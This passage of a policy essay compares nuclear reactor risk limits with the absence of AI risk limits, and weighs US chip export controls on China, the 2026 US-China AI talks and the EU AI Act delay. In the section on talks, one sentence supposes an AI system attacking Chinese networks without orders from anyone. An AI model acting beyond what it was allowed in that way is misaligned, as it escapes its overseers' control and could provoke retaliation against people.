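The comparison between reactors and AI is imperfect because nuclear engineers can estimate risks from the failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas the 5% comes from a survey of opinions. But a regulator wouldn't relax its standards for that reason, since ONR asks operators to offset uncertainty with more conservative designs.

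As with AI companies' safety thresholds, a bigger benefit doesn't allow an operator to exceed these limits. But ONR may let an existing plant run above its limits for a while if the operator has no practicable way to make it safer soon. The limit for large accidents covers a site's total risk, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the risk into many negligible parts.

AI has no equivalent limit on probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers increasingly measure only marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to some baseline, and don't agree on the baseline. A nuclear operator using this method could justify a dangerous reactor by pointing to an equally dangerous one next door. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that arms-race logic took the place of a limit because governments never decided how much AI risk to tolerate.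 That is plausible, although nuclear regulators had a much easier task because they could build on decades of data about how industrial machinery fails.

### Slowing the rival

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. This is its main policy for staying ahead. In December 2025, Chhabra told senators that of the factors under American control, access to the chips and machines was the most important one that could help China catch up. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers made perhaps a hundred times as many of them.

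Export controls can be a better bet than racing because they may improve a country's chance of winning without making its own developers less careful. In the earlier example, racing was worthwhile only if w was below 0.8. Suppose export controls add 10 percentage points to the chance of winning and 1 point to the risk of catastrophe. They are worthwhile if w is below 0.91, so a government with a w of 0.85 should restrict chips but not race. If the controls instead add 5 points of risk, the cutoff falls to 0.67, which makes them a worse bet than racing.

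How much risk export controls add depends on how China responds. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that they have blocked cooperation on AI safety and provoked Chinese restrictions on rare earths and other critical minerals. It also suggests that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, if it thought American companies were close to AGI, but it gives no evidence that Chinese leaders are considering this.

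The controls have also been less strict than the rhetoric about winning suggests. Chhabra urged the government not to allow exports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

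Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have restricted this, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. The Commerce Department issued a replacement on November 16, 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the new rule restricts sales to outside data centers in countries under an arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) lists these as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

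The US government has also restricted an American developer. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026). Such an order loses the company customers and doesn't speed up the arrival of the next model.

### What is China trying to do?

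The case for all these measures is weaker if China isn't trying to build superintelligence. People on both sides of the debate over controls say that Chinese AI work concentrates heavily on applications. Chhabra, who wants tighter controls, said that China is "expressly focused on adoption" in both software and robots. The Cairo Review essay, which opposes the controls, says that China's leading AI companies all concentrate on civilian uses and have few or no links to the military.

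They disagree about what this means. Chhabra thinks the Communist Party wants to dominate the most important technologies and make other countries depend on it. He also cites "military-civil fusion", a Chinese doctrine of putting commercial technology to military use. The doctrine is good evidence that the army will use whatever the companies build, but it doesn't show that anyone has told those companies to build superintelligence.

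China may still be interested in superintelligence despite its emphasis on applications. A country with plenty of factories and electricity but too few advanced chips would probably start with applications whatever its long-term aims. According to Chhabra, China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. How China uses additional chips would be better evidence of its aims. If the state steered a large supply of H200s toward a few enormous training runs, that would suggest a race to the frontier, but the case for a race would look weaker if most of the chips ran existing models for factories, hospitals and phone apps.

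Goldstein thinks China is determined to erase the American lead in computing power and is interested in safeguards mainly to reduce the American advantage. That may be true, but American officials have similar motives when they restrict chips. A government can keep to safeguards even if it wants them partly because they slow its rival.

### Talks with China and a delay in Europe

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, shortly after the new chip rule. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its own account, China said that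 AI should stay "always under human control".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included this.

An incident channel can lower the risk of catastrophe. If an AI system attacks Chinese networks without orders from anyone in the American government, a quick call might prevent retaliation. The channel doesn't require either side to slow down or give up any chance of winning, so even a government that put w close to zero could accept it.

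Slowing down together would require much more than what was announced in Shenzhen. In its June report on AI that improves itself, which Goldstein discusses, Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that earlier arms treaties took decades to build. Nothing in the Shenzhen announcements lets either government check what the other is doing, so neither has much new reason to expect the other to wait.

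The European Union, by contrast, has delayed some of its own rules. Its AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or run medical devices. In July 2026, an amendment postponed these duties by 16 months for some systems, to December 2027, and by 12 months for others, to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

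The delay has little to do with catastrophe, even though it looks like deregulation for the sake of the race. The postponed rules deal mainly with harms such as discrimination and faulty products, and the Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Officials also wanted more time to write the technical standards that companies would have to meet. The delay leaves people less protected for a year or so in exchange for lower costs to business. Governments make such trade-offs all the time, and they can make this one without believing that AI will bring an enormous payoff.

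### Do governments act as though the prize were unbounded?

American policy suggests that officials trade off a lead in AI against Nvidia's revenue, rare earths and a working relationship with Beijing. A government that put no limit on the value of winning wouldn't give up any measurable part of its lead for chip sales or a friendlier summit. Some supporters of chip sales argue that the sales help America stay ahead by keeping China dependent on American technology. Chhabra rejects this because he expects China to buy the chips only until it can make its own. If officials believed the supporters' argument, selling chips would fit an unbounded desire to win, but their efforts to stop Chinese companies from renting the same technology would be harder to explain.

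Governments don't act as if catastrophe were infinitely bad either. If they did, they would have tried to stop frontier development, or at least set a limit on the risk.

One possible explanation is that officials don't believe what they say about AI. They may expect a very useful technology, comparable to the internet, and talk about decisive victory because it helps win budgets and votes. According to the Cairo Review essay, the belief is sincere and most policymakers in Washington now hold it. That is hard to reconcile with the year and a half in which Chinese companies could rent the best chips abroad, though a slow bureaucracy could account for part of the delay.

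Politicians may also care mostly about what happens before they leave office. If a 5% risk of catastrophe is spread evenly over a century, only 0.2% falls within a four-year term. A short horizon also reduces the weight they give to the prize and makes this quarter's trade figures matter more. But this explanation gets weaker as transformative AI gets closer. If Amodei's forecast of one to three years is right, both the prize and the danger could arrive before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

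Ordinary government routine explains the details best. Departments have fixed budgets and separate responsibilities, and nobody's job is to estimate the value of winning the race or the harm from losing control. A nuclear inspector applies a limit of 1 in 100,000, and an export official processes license applications. Disbelief and short horizons may still help explain why nobody has changed this.

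Routine would also explain why governments are much stricter about reactors than about AI. Stern and Wiener noted in 2006 that the White House reviewed the costs and benefits of health and environmental rules but had no comparable process for counterterrorism and national security. They wanted an expert office to weigh all the risks a security measure would reduce against all those it would increase. For the AI race, such an office would have to estimate how much each policy changes the chances of victory and catastrophe, and judge how bad a safe Chinese victory would be compared with extinction.
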